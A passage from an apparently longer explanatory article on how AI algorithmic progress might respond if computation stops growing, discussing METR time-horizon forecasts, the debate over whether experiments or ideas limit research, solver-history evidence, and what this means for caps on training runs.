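A low count of doublings is plausible because the relevant effort arguably includes the decades of academic work behind CPLEX 6.5. Counting only the company's own programmers gives a tiny starting base, many doublings and a low r. Erdil and colleagues describe the same problem for any young field, where a narrow measure of effort can grow much faster than a broad one.

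### If computation stops growing

All of these estimates come from decades in which computers became faster. In several of the fields Grace studied, software gains were about as large as hardware gains, possibly because more powerful computers made new algorithms practical. Some of the gains attributed to researchers may therefore be due to better hardware.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, forecast the time horizon defined by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that AI agents complete with 50% success. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their main model, the effort I in the Jones equation consists entirely of computation for experiments, so efficiency eventually grows r times as fast as computation. Halving the growth rate of computation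 therefore also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

They applied this to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI agents would then manage one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as they would if the old trend continued. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. They also compared AI models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and the time horizon rose with training computation at roughly the rate their forecasting model requires. This result supports their assumption about larger training runs, but it does not test whether experiments or ideas limit the search for better algorithms.

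If computation stopped growing, algorithms in this model would keep improving, but ever more slowly. Suppose that efficiency now doubles every year and β is 1. With constant experimental computation, efficiency would grow linearly instead of exponentially. After ten years it would be about 8 times as high as today, compared with 1,024 times if the doubling had continued.

Eth and Davidson doubt that fixed hardware would be so limiting. More efficient software reduces the computation each experiment needs, so researchers could run more experiments on the same chips. They could also learn from small runs, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. A large workforce of AI researchers might design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and turn to methods such as prompting and fine-tuning that need little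 computation.

The two sides disagree about what kind of experiment a discovery requires. If researchers need to match the abilities of today's best model, each efficiency gain lets them run more experiments, and the feedback loop works even with a fixed supply of chips. If they need a run with as many operations as today's largest, an efficiency gain improves the resulting model but does not reduce the compute the run needs. Scale-dependent improvements suggest the second case, because small trials can miss them. Extrapolating from small runs could partly overcome this, but the wide range of Gundlach and colleagues' projections shows how uncertain such extrapolation is.

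Solver history offers evidence for both views. Recent SAT solvers clearly beat old ones even on a 1999 computer, so most of the newer ideas did not need modern machines to work. This does not show that their inventors could have found them using only 1999 machines. In linear programming, the gain depended heavily on scale. If we again assume eight doublings of effort, the 4-fold speedup on the smallest airlift model gives an r of 0.25, and the 1,695-fold speedup on the largest gives 1.34. If computers had been too small for the large models, the same research would have seemed to bring very poor returns.

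Eth and Davidson acknowledge that researchers may have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale, and that returns could diminish faster once the scale stops changing. This is one reason they lowered their estimate of r.

Forethought argues that the same evidence could also raise a forecast, since each new scale may make new improvements possible. If training runs grew from about 10²⁷ operations to 10³² and then stopped growing, AI researchers could find many improvements that would have been useless at the smaller scale.

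Scale dependence also matters for policy. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations. Its drafters assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, so they want to restrict algorithm research too. At that rate, after five years a run at the cap would match a run 243 times as large using the original algorithms. If algorithms improved only half as fast on a logarithmic scale once runs stopped growing, the factor would be about 16, and the cap would be much more effective even without limits on research.

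Forethought expects the reverse for plans that let computation grow while slowing algorithm research. A better design becomes easier to notice as its advantage grows with scale. If nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one might now beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, and researchers would notice that gain without looking for it.
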